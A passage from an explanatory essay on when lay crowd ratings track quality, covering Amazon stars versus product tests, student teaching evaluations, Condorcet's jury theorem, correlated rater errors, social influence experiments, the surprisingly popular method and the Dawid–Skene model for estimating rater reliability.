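Online shops probably run the largest lay rating system. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon's average ratings with laboratory results from *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine. It covered 1,272 products in 120 categories where buyers should broadly agree on what counts as better, such as car seats, air filters and smoke alarms.

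When two products had different average ratings, the higher-rated one did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). If both kinds of score follow bell curves, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. On the same assumption, the news crowd's correlation of 0.66 would put about 73% of pairs in the right order.

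More raters would not fix this, because the ratings erred in a consistent direction. Between products with equal test scores, buyers gave more stars to the more expensive one or the one from a premium brand. The Fiscal Times' *Here’s Why You Shouldn’t Trust Those Product Reviews on Amazon* gives the total as 344,157 ratings, an average of about 270 per product, although many products had too few for a stable score. The stars also did not predict second-hand prices.

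Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the main finding with German product tests. TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?* reports that the test winner also had the best Amazon rating in 69 of 224 categories (31%). This is less damning than it sounds, because the categories averaged about six products each. Picking at random would find the winner at least 17% of the time, and more often if many categories contained only two or three products. Star ratings matched test results better for new products than for old ones, for which the researchers found no link.

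The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson replied to De Langhe and colleagues in *Imperfect Progress* (2016). He argues that reviews often greatly improve people's ability to estimate quality, that shoppers decide for themselves how to combine them with other information, and that only a small minority consult *Consumer Reports*. In their response, *Star wars* (2016), De Langhe and colleagues say he also questions whether objective performance even matters. This last point is the strongest objection to their study, because someone who gives a vacuum cleaner five stars for being quiet and handsome has not misjudged its suction, and may have been asked a different question than the expert testers were.

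De Langhe and colleagues answer that objective performance matters, which is hard to dispute for a smoke alarm or a car seat. But Simonson's objection limits what we can conclude from the 57%. Star ratings may predict reasonably well whether the next buyer will be pleased, even though they are a poor substitute for a laboratory test. The second-hand prices are some evidence against this defence, since a product that keeps pleasing its owners should presumably hold its value.

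### Student ratings and learning

Nearly all North American colleges and universities ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings in hiring and promotion decisions. The best test of whether the ratings reflect learning comes from courses taught in parallel sections, with different teachers but the same outline and final exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores.

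A much-cited 1981 review by Cohen put the correlation between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned at 0.43. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such studies and found that the smallest ones had inflated this figure. Many covered ten or fewer sections of a course. With ten sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results, so published small studies tend to overstate the correlation. Results also varied widely. Two studies of five sections each, both published by the same researcher in 1953, gave correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. The largest study, with 190 sections, gave 0.04.

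The average over all 97 studies, allowing for real differences between them, was 0.23. After Uttl and colleagues corrected for the bias of small studies in four different ways, it fell to between 0.08 and 0.12. Because students usually choose their own sections, it matters whether a study allowed for how able or well prepared they already were. In the 34 studies that did, the corrected estimates ran from −0.06 to 0.08.

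Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers, though the evidence is a little less decisive than that. When they left out two extreme results, the studies that allowed for student ability had an average correlation of 0.20 before correction, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.34, so the case for a correlation of exactly zero depends on the correction methods. A weak link remains possible, but one as strong as Cohen's looks very unlikely. They also cite two large studies in which students of highly rated teachers did worse in follow-up courses.

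Defenders of student ratings mostly argue about how universities should use them. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, point out that students see teaching first-hand many times, which no visiting assessor does. They want the ratings to be one source of evidence among several. Linse (2017) argues that ratings can still be informative about teaching even though they are widely misused. Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, urge readers of critical studies to ask how well the results generalise. That question is reasonable here, because courses with many parallel sections are often introductory, and a common final exam measures only part of what a good teacher passes on.

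The point about first-hand experience is the strongest of these replies. Students are well placed to report whether a teacher explained things clearly or returned work on time. But they may not know how much they learned compared with what another teacher would have taught them, and exam scores suggest that they mostly don't. Cook and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that the ratings can introduce discrimination and encourage poor practice.

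### Visible and hidden quality

One explanation for the whole pattern is that crowds succeed when the signs of quality are visible to anyone and fail when they are hidden from people without training. Visible signs are ones that an untrained person can notice and knows how to count for or against the item, such as the anger in a headline. Lay raters lack the knowledge to read the signs of quality in a surgeon's dissection of lymph nodes.

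Raters can also misjudge quality because they lack information, however well trained they are. Someone who owns one smoke alarm, even an engineer, can't tell whether another brand would have sounded sooner. De Langhe told CU Boulder that a proper comparison means testing the alternatives side by side, under the same conditions and with measuring instruments. Students who fill in an evaluation form before the final exam have a similar problem, since much of the evidence about their learning doesn't exist yet. The remedy in these cases is more information, whereas raters who lack knowledge need training or an expert.

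This explanation must predict something that can be checked separately, because it would explain nothing if researchers called quality hidden whenever a crowd failed. The operations studied by Ketel and colleagues allow one such check. A layperson can probably see whether a surgeon's two hands work well together, but judging whether the surgeon is handling tissue too roughly requires knowing how much force the tissue can withstand. The crowd should therefore have been better at judging the use of both hands, and it was. Its intraclass correlation with the specialists was 0.23 for use of both hands and −0.08 for tissue handling, and the correlations between its ratings and blood loss were −0.66 and 0.02, respectively. The intervals around all four figures are wide, so this is at most weak evidence for the explanation.

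*Beyond the Stars* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants used earlier participants' star ratings to choose between paid quizzes. The researchers fixed the prices and made the differences between the quizzes easy to observe. Ratings raised participants' earnings in markets where one quiz was better for everyone. They had no effect where the better quiz depended on the participant's age, because the average combined ratings from people with opposite needs. Averaged stars can evidently carry information about quality when raters can observe it and want the same thing.

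Hospital patients can tell whether staff are polite, but seldom whether a treatment was the right one. Brookings' *Online patient reviews* describes two studies of British hospitals in which the correlations between patients' online ratings and outcomes such as death and readmission rates ranged from 0 to −0.31. Hospitals with better ratings tended to have fewer bad outcomes, but the link was weak.

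The simulator study offers little evidence that some healthcare training brings raters closer to experts. The 25 volunteers with a healthcare education, mostly care workers and nurses, were slightly further from the surgeons' scores than the other volunteers. Olsen and colleagues had already found that medical students could not assess the same kind of operation. Perhaps only experience close to the procedure helps. Alternatively, the two surgeons may have developed their own standard while practising together on other videos, one that nobody else could have guessed. Their scores did distinguish trainees from experienced surgeons, which counts partly against this explanation.

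Poor scales, rather than poor judgment, are a serious alternative explanation for the star ratings. *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* reports five laboratory studies and an analysis of over 400,000 observations from Airbnb, in which people gave lower ratings when they had expected more. An excellent product can therefore get fewer stars than a mediocre one that exceeded its buyers' expectations, even if everybody judged accurately. Standards may also drift over time. ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* describes an increase in five-star ratings from both expert and non-expert reviewers, and warns that ratings would stop being informative to new customers if they rose without products improving.

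Some ratings don't come from honest buyers. In an experiment by the British consumer group Which?, reported in BEUC's *Fake reviews can mislead people into choosing poor-quality products*, inflated stars raised the share of people choosing a product that had failed laboratory tests from 10.5% to 16.3%. Adding fake review text raised it to 23.1%. The experiment shows that manipulation works on shoppers, but not how much it contributes to the mismatch between Amazon's stars and product tests.

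The rating scale is a weaker explanation for the surgery results, because the specialists used the same scale on the same clips and their scores still correlated with scores on the detailed checklist. Ketel and colleagues nevertheless think the scale was too crude for such a complex operation.

Disagreement among the experts doesn't explain the crowds' poor match with them on the climate articles either, because the scientists largely agreed. It may have mattered more in the simulator study, where one of the two surgeons gave scores several points lower than the other's. The reliability of their scores was only 0.61, which would limit anyone's agreement with them.

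A narrow range of quality is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it lowers any correlation. Consultant surgeons performed all the oesophagus operations, many competing products may perform almost identically, and parallel sections of one course share an outline and an exam, which leaves less room for teachers to make a difference. This objection can be answered for the surgery study, because specialists found differences between clips that the crowd scored almost alike. The research on star ratings and student ratings compares lay ratings only with tests and exams, so it doesn't show whether an expert who had bought the same single product, or sat through the same course, would have judged any better.

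## Independent errors, shared errors and the size of the crowd

Amazon's star ratings come from very large crowds, but they still predicted product tests poorly. This is a problem for the second premise, that averaging removes raters' errors. Averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share, so the more error they share, the less a bigger crowd helps.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority in a larger crowd is more likely to be right than the majority in a smaller one (counting only odd numbers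 of voters, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the crowd grows.

Suppose three raters are each independently right 70% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such raters, it is right about 92% of the time. But when raters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25%.

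Adding raters can also lower accuracy when some are much better than others. If two people who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. A later section covers whether giving better raters more weight solves this problem.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters can't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret can still make the same mistake because they all heard the same lying witness.

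An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose nine items in ten are straightforward, and each rater judges these correctly 75% of the time. The tenth is misleading, and each rater judges it correctly only 25% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, as before. A majority of three is right 77.5% of the time, close to the 78.4% under full independence. But even a huge crowd cannot exceed 90%, because it gets nearly every straightforward item right and nearly every misleading item wrong. A trial with three raters per item would therefore be a poor guide to how a crowd of a thousand would do.

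### The effective number of raters

A similar limit applies to numerical ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of the item's true quality, a bias b that all raters share on every item, and an error that varies from item to item. This error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two raters' errors on the same item have correlation r.

The average of n ratings is off by b plus the average of the n varying errors. To find the variance of that average, add up the n individual variances, each σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different raters, each rσ², and divide the total by n². This gives

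expected squared error = b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is zero, the second term is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. Otherwise it never falls below rσ². *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same factor for yes-or-no votes.

The effective number of raters is the number of raters with independent errors whose average would have the same variance:

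effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n raters have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of r, the average of their ratings is as precise as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) raters with independent errors. For 30 raters with r = 0.1, this effective number is 30 / 3.9, or about 7.7. Adding more raters with the same r can't raise it above 1/r, which is 10.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 raters | 30 raters | 100 raters | Limit |
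|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Even a small correlation between raters' errors limits the benefit of a large crowd. At r = 0.1, going from 10 raters to 100 costs ten times as much but less than doubles the effective number of independent raters. For a crowd of 30, halving that correlation would raise the effective number more than adding any number of raters could. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Correlated errors may be why Bhuiyan's crowds rated climate articles no better with 25 raters than with 15.

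The effective number does not account for the constant bias b. If b is 1 point and σ is 2 points, a single rater's expected squared error is 1 + 4, or 5. For the average of 30 raters with r = 0.1, it is 1 + 0.52, or 1.52, and about two-thirds of that comes from the bias. Like uniform harshness, this bias does not change rankings, but correlated errors that vary between items distort both rankings and averages.

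Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated effective numbers for language-inference questions similar to Snow and colleagues' textual entailment task. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the question set, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The effective numbers are probably too high, because Kohli drew the labels from the answers of 100 people per question and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of those same 100. A misconception that most of them held would therefore not count as an error.

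Kohli also tested nine AI models from seven model families. The average correlation between their errors on the main collection was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

### Where shared errors come from

Raters can make the same errors even when they are kept apart, because they share misconceptions and rely on the same surface cues. For example, the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people believe it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is large and historically important. Amazon's buyers apparently relied on surface cues when they gave more stars to premium brands.

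Even accurate knowledge can produce a shared error. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 20th-century artworks. The professionals knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tended to guess low on unfamiliar ones. The average professional correctly placed a $100,000 work above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each guess was reasonable for one person with little else to go on, but every vote relied on the same background fact, so the tally counted that fact once for each person.

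Raters can also copy one another's errors when they see one another's ratings. This is the easiest source of shared error for a rating system's operators to control, because they decide what raters see.

### Seeing one another's ratings

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran two experiments on a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

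In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between independent groups. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

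Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently, so the experiment had no outside measure of quality. It shows that social influence makes a crowd's verdict partly arbitrary, but not that the verdict is wrong. A real rating site has only one history, so its operators can't tell which hits would have failed with different early visitors. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity in a market with 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

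Questions with factual answers allow a more direct test of whether influence makes crowds less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average guess, all twelve guesses or nothing, depending on the question.

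A few enormous guesses can make a plain average inaccurate. The first guesses at the number of murders averaged 838, but the true number was 198. Across all six questions, the average was closer to the truth than an individual's guess only 21.3% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting back gave a much better estimate of 174 murders, so the researchers measured the crowd's accuracy on this logarithmic scale. The problem is less serious for ratings from one to five, because nobody can give a rating above five.

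Over five rounds, students who saw other people's guesses became more confident, and their guesses moved closer together. But the crowd's error did not fall significantly, and the truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students' individual estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that individuals can improve without any gain for the crowd, because of an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

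crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. Their individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the variance of their guesses is 25. If they see each other's guesses and move to 10 and 12, the average individual squared error falls to 2. But the variance falls to 1, so the crowd's squared error is still 1.

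Farrell's point matters when the goal is for individuals to leave with better answers. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six estimated proportions, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale over three rounds of seeing one another's answers. But a platform that uses only the average gains nothing from this convergence, and it can no longer use a wide spread of ratings as a warning sign.

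In the Zurich experiment, the crowd's error fell slightly under influence, especially when students saw the group average, so the experiment did not show that influence makes a crowd's answer worse. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to the questions used, for which the displayed average was usually too high and the crowd's logarithmic estimate too low, so the students moved in the right direction.

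In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) had nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers answer up to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On a typical question, the crowd's answer was better than about 65% of individual answers. Over all twenty questions in a topic, the crowd did better than about 85% of individuals. It ranked higher over a whole topic because it was consistent, while even the best individuals sometimes answered badly.

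Some workers first saw the crowd's running answer, others saw the three most recent answers, and others saw three answers from the most confident people. Only the running answer made the crowd less accurate. Simoiu and colleagues note that many rating sites show their users the running answer. A site could avoid the problem by hiding the average from raters until they submit their own ratings, although people who only want to read the ratings would still need to see it.

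Other experiments have found that influence helps. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and concluded that the effect depends jointly on how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how likely a question was to draw confident but wrong answers. This is discouraging for lay raters, because it means discussion helps least with the misconceptions that averaging also fails to remove. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes drawing on the people who keep their own estimates after seeing everyone else's.

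### The "surprisingly popular" answer

If most raters share a misconception but a few know better, the majority will be wrong even if everyone answers independently. Prelec and colleagues devised a way to select the informed minority's answer without identifying its members. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people, on average, predicted.

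Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes, and they expect 90% of people to agree because they have no reason to think the question is difficult. The other forty say no. They know that the capital is Harrisburg and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 60% will say yes. The average prediction is therefore that 78% will say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%) and 22% will say no. Since 40% actually said no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is also the correct one.

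The theory behind the method compares the real world, where 60% of people say yes, with an imaginary one in which Philadelphia is the capital and perhaps 90% would say yes. People who aren't sure which world they live in will predict a figure between the two, so the actual vote will fall below the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues proved that the method always selects the answer best supported by the available evidence if the crowd is infinitely large and its members reason ideally about the evidence and about one another.

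The simpler method of giving confident people more votes doesn't solve the Philadelphia problem, because people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

They tested their method on 490 items, which included state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It largely corrected the bias in art prices, because it in effect classed a work as expensive once about a quarter of voters did.

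The overall figure probably overstates the benefit for ordinary rating tasks, because the researchers chose many items on which majorities go wrong. Each item about capitals named the largest city in a state, which people often mistake for the capital, as they do with Philadelphia. The method cut errors on these items by 48%. For the trivia test, the researchers picked 80 questions, about half of which the majority had answered wrongly in pilot studies. Even so, errors fell by only 14%. The trivia participants were the only ones from Mechanical Turk, so they most resembled the crowds that companies hire. On 81% of the trivia questions, their average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left the method little information to use. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find prediction too hard tend to guess an even split, which moves the result back towards the majority's answer.

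Poor predictions can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 95% of raters correctly judge a post to be harmless, but on average they expect 97% to do so. "Harmful" then gets 5% of the votes against a predicted 3%, and the method selects it. Ideal reasoners would not make this mistake, but real people could easily overestimate agreement by two points. Raters who want a particular answer to win can also deliberately underestimate its share of the votes. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers and accurate predictions.

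The method is less well understood when raters have to rank several items. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it to full rankings, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends it to cases where each person ranks only some of the items. But according to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), researchers don't yet fully know when the ranking version finds the true ranking or how many people it needs.

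No version of the method can supply knowledge that the whole crowd lacks. About a third of a crowd may know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but perhaps none of the workers who scored the oesophagus operations knew how much force the tissue could withstand. If so, asking them to predict one another's scores would not have helped.

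## Estimating each rater's reliability without knowing the right answers

The surprisingly popular method selects an answer but doesn't identify which raters are reliable. If statistical learning can identify them from the ratings alone, which is the third premise, a platform could give better raters more influence without paying experts to check their work.

Two people who usually find the right answer will usually agree, because there is only one right answer. Someone who guesses will agree with others only by chance. How often a rater agrees with others therefore indicates how accurate the rater is, as long as nothing except the truth makes raters agree.

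### Three raters are enough

Suppose several raters answer yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Each rater is right with some probability p, whichever answer is correct, and the raters' errors are independent. Define a rater's skill as

s = 2p − 1

Skill is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Now code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The product of two raters' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. With balanced classes, the average of this product is also the correlation between their labels. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

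correlation = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = s₁ × s₂

One correlation can't separate two skills, since 0.32 could be 0.8 × 0.4 or 0.64 × 0.5. But a third rater gives us three correlations for three unknown skills. Multiplying the two correlations that involve rater 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only rater 1's skill:

s₁² = (c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃

Suppose raters 1 and 2 correlate at 0.32, raters 1 and 3 at 0.16, and raters 2 and 3 at 0.08. Then s₁² is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08, or 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8. Dividing 0.32 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives skills of 0.4 for rater 2 and 0.2 for rater 3. Since p = (1 + s) / 2, the three raters are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The calculation identifies a rater who is right on 90% of the items even though no two raters agree on more than 66% of them.

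The estimate needs a lot of data because it divides by a correlation that may be small. With 100 items, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1. The 0.08 could easily come out as 0.18, which would lower rater 1's estimated accuracy to 77%, or as a negative number, which the formula can't use. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, proved a limit that applies to every method of estimating reliability in this setting. Under this limit, the number of items needed for the same precision rises about sixteenfold if the raters available for comparison are half as skilled, and fourfold if each rater answers half as large a share of the items, because any two raters then share only a quarter as many items.

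With more than three raters, there are many trios to choose from. Bonald and Combes compare each rater with the two others whose labels correlate most strongly. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) instead describes a method that places each rater in several trios to get several estimates of the rater's error rate, and also calculates a confidence interval.

### What a shared error does to the estimate

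Suppose raters 2 and 3 both tend to mistake confident writing for accurate writing. They are still right 70% and 60% of the time, but they are now both wrong on 18% of the items, compared with 12% if their errors were independent. They are also both right more often, so the correlation between them rises from 0.08 to 0.32. The other two correlations stay the same.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if raters 2 and 3 share errors |
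|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The formula now gives s₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.16, so the best rater's estimated accuracy falls to 70%. The second rater's estimate rises to 90%. The calculation attributes all the agreement between raters 2 and 3 to skill, although much of it comes from their shared mistake.

Weighting the raters by these estimates would make the verdict less accurate than a simple majority vote. If errors are independent, the best weight for a rater is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. The false estimates give rater 2 a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.85 each, so rater 2 outvotes the other two combined. The weighted verdict is right 70% of the time, compared with about 79% for a simple majority.

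With only three raters, the data can't reveal the mistake. Three raters with independent errors and accuracies of 70%, 90% and 70% would produce exactly the same correlations. A fourth rater helps because there are then six correlations from which to estimate four unknown skills, and an error shared by only two raters will generally make the model fit poorly. But if all the raters share a misconception, their answers can fit the model perfectly, with the misconception in place of the truth. Choosing the most strongly correlated pair for comparison, as Bonald and Combes do, doesn't protect against shared errors, because they can cause the strong correlation.

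### Telling good raters from bad ones

The correlations also don't show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, and more ratings of the same kind can't resolve this. Reversing the sign of every skill leaves the product of any two unchanged, so raters who are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time produce the same correlations as raters who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time.

Most methods assume that raters do better than chance on average. Bonald and Combes require the raters' skills to add up to more than zero and at least three raters to have nonzero skill. The method can then detect a few raters who do worse than chance. If someone misread the instructions and swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would correlate negatively with those of good raters, and reversing them would make them useful. The assumption is reasonable for most labelling work, but it would fail on questions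 chosen because most people get them wrong.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The three-rater formula requires each rater to be equally accurate on both classes. That is often unrealistic, since a cautious moderator may catch nearly every harmful post but also flag many harmless ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that drops this requirement. It also allows more than two classes and doesn't require them to be equally common. They developed it to estimate how often observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the patients' true responses.

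The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives that label to an item of that class. In one of the original examples, five anaesthetists used a four-point scale to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) fits the model to these data and estimates that, for patients in class 1, the first anaesthetist had an 86% chance of giving the correct grade, a 10% chance of giving grade 2, and a 2% chance each of giving grades 3 and 4.

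They also fitted it to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. Four of the dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth but less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better on decayed teeth. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. Some applications need one number per rater, and *CROWDLAB* (2022) calculates it by averaging the rater's probabilities of a correct label across the classes.

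The model assumes that raters' errors are independent once an item's true class is fixed. The probability that an item belongs to a class is then proportional to

how common the class is × the probability of rater 1's label given that class × the probability of rater 2's label given that class × …

and so on for every rater who labelled the item. If we knew the confusion matrices, we could use this formula to estimate the classes. If we knew the classes, we could estimate the matrices by counting each rater's mistakes. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between the two. The maximization step estimates the matrices and the class frequencies from the current class probabilities, and the expectation step then recalculates the class probabilities.

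Suppose five people say whether each of eight posts is harmful. The procedure can start from the share of raters who said yes.

| Post | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | Starting probability of harm | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 40% | 62% | 90% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% | 89% | 97% |
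| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | no | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | yes | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% | 38% | 10% |

The starting probabilities add up to 4, so the expected number of harmful posts is four of the eight. Ana flagged posts 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 2.8, so her estimated chance of flagging a harmful post is 2.8 / 4, or 70%. Cara flagged posts 3, 4, 5 and 8, whose probabilities add up to 2.4, so her estimated chance is 60%. The same calculation for harmless posts gives Ana a 70% chance of passing one and Cara 60%. Ben's figures match Ana's, and Dan's and Eve's match Cara's.

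The expectation step now recalculates the probability that post 1, which Ana and Ben flagged and the other three raters passed, is harmful. If the post is harmful, the probability of these labels is 0.7² × 0.4³, or 0.0314. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.3² × 0.6³, or 0.0194. The current estimate is that half of the posts are harmful, so the probability that this one is harmful is 0.0314 / (0.0314 + 0.0194), or 62%. After one round, the estimate already favors harmful, although most of the raters called the post harmless.

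In the second round, the new probabilities raise Ana's and Ben's estimated accuracy to 82% and lower the others' to 57%. The probability that post 1 is harmful then rises to 90%. With further rounds, Ana's and Ben's estimated accuracy moves towards 100% and the others' towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

If Ana and Ben are careful raters, the procedure has corrected the majority's errors on posts 1 and 8. But the result would be the same if Ben had copied all his answers from Ana. The procedure would fail badly on the opening section's table of six raters. Starting from the vote shares, EM would converge on the answers of the three raters who judged by length and give them perfect scores. It would estimate that the other three were each right on one answer in four, when they were actually right on three in four.

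### Limits of the model

Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but EM can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so the starting point matters. Starting from vote shares steers EM towards solutions in which most raters are competent.

The sign ambiguity also remains. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) show that the model fits yes-or-no labels equally well if the two classes are swapped and every rater is treated as adversarial. They rule out that solution by requiring each rater's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, the total expected from random labelling. They advise against this restriction when some raters really are adversarial, and they call a mostly adversarial crowd an open problem.

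The matrices can also require more data than researchers have. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model needs L(L − 1) numbers per rater for L classes. A simpler version needs L numbers because it assumes that a rater's mistakes within a class are spread evenly over the wrong labels. The simplest needs only one because it also assumes that the rater is equally accurate on every class. Fitting the full model to the anaesthetists' 315 ratings meant estimating 60 error probabilities and three class frequencies. Pullin and colleagues estimate that only 7 or 8% of the 45 patients, about three people, belonged to the rarest class.

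With so few cases, EM often estimates an error probability as exactly zero, which would mean the rater can never make that mistake. Pullin and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version, which keeps the estimates away from zero and one by starting from a weak assumption about every rater. By default, this assumption counts for about as much as eight earlier ratings in each class, 60% of them correct.

Even this version assigned 40 of the 45 patients to a class with near certainty. Some of that certainty may be unjustified, because one anaesthetist had graded every patient three times, several weeks apart. The model treats the three grades as independent evidence, but someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way again.

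With only two raters, the labels don't contain enough information to separate the raters' error rates, so researchers need other data or assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine labels from two AI classifiers. It based its starting estimates on 400 human labels and assumed that both classifiers were more often right than wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) treats candidate computer programs as the raters and uses the same model to score their reliability by comparing their behaviour.

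### Testing the assumptions on real labels

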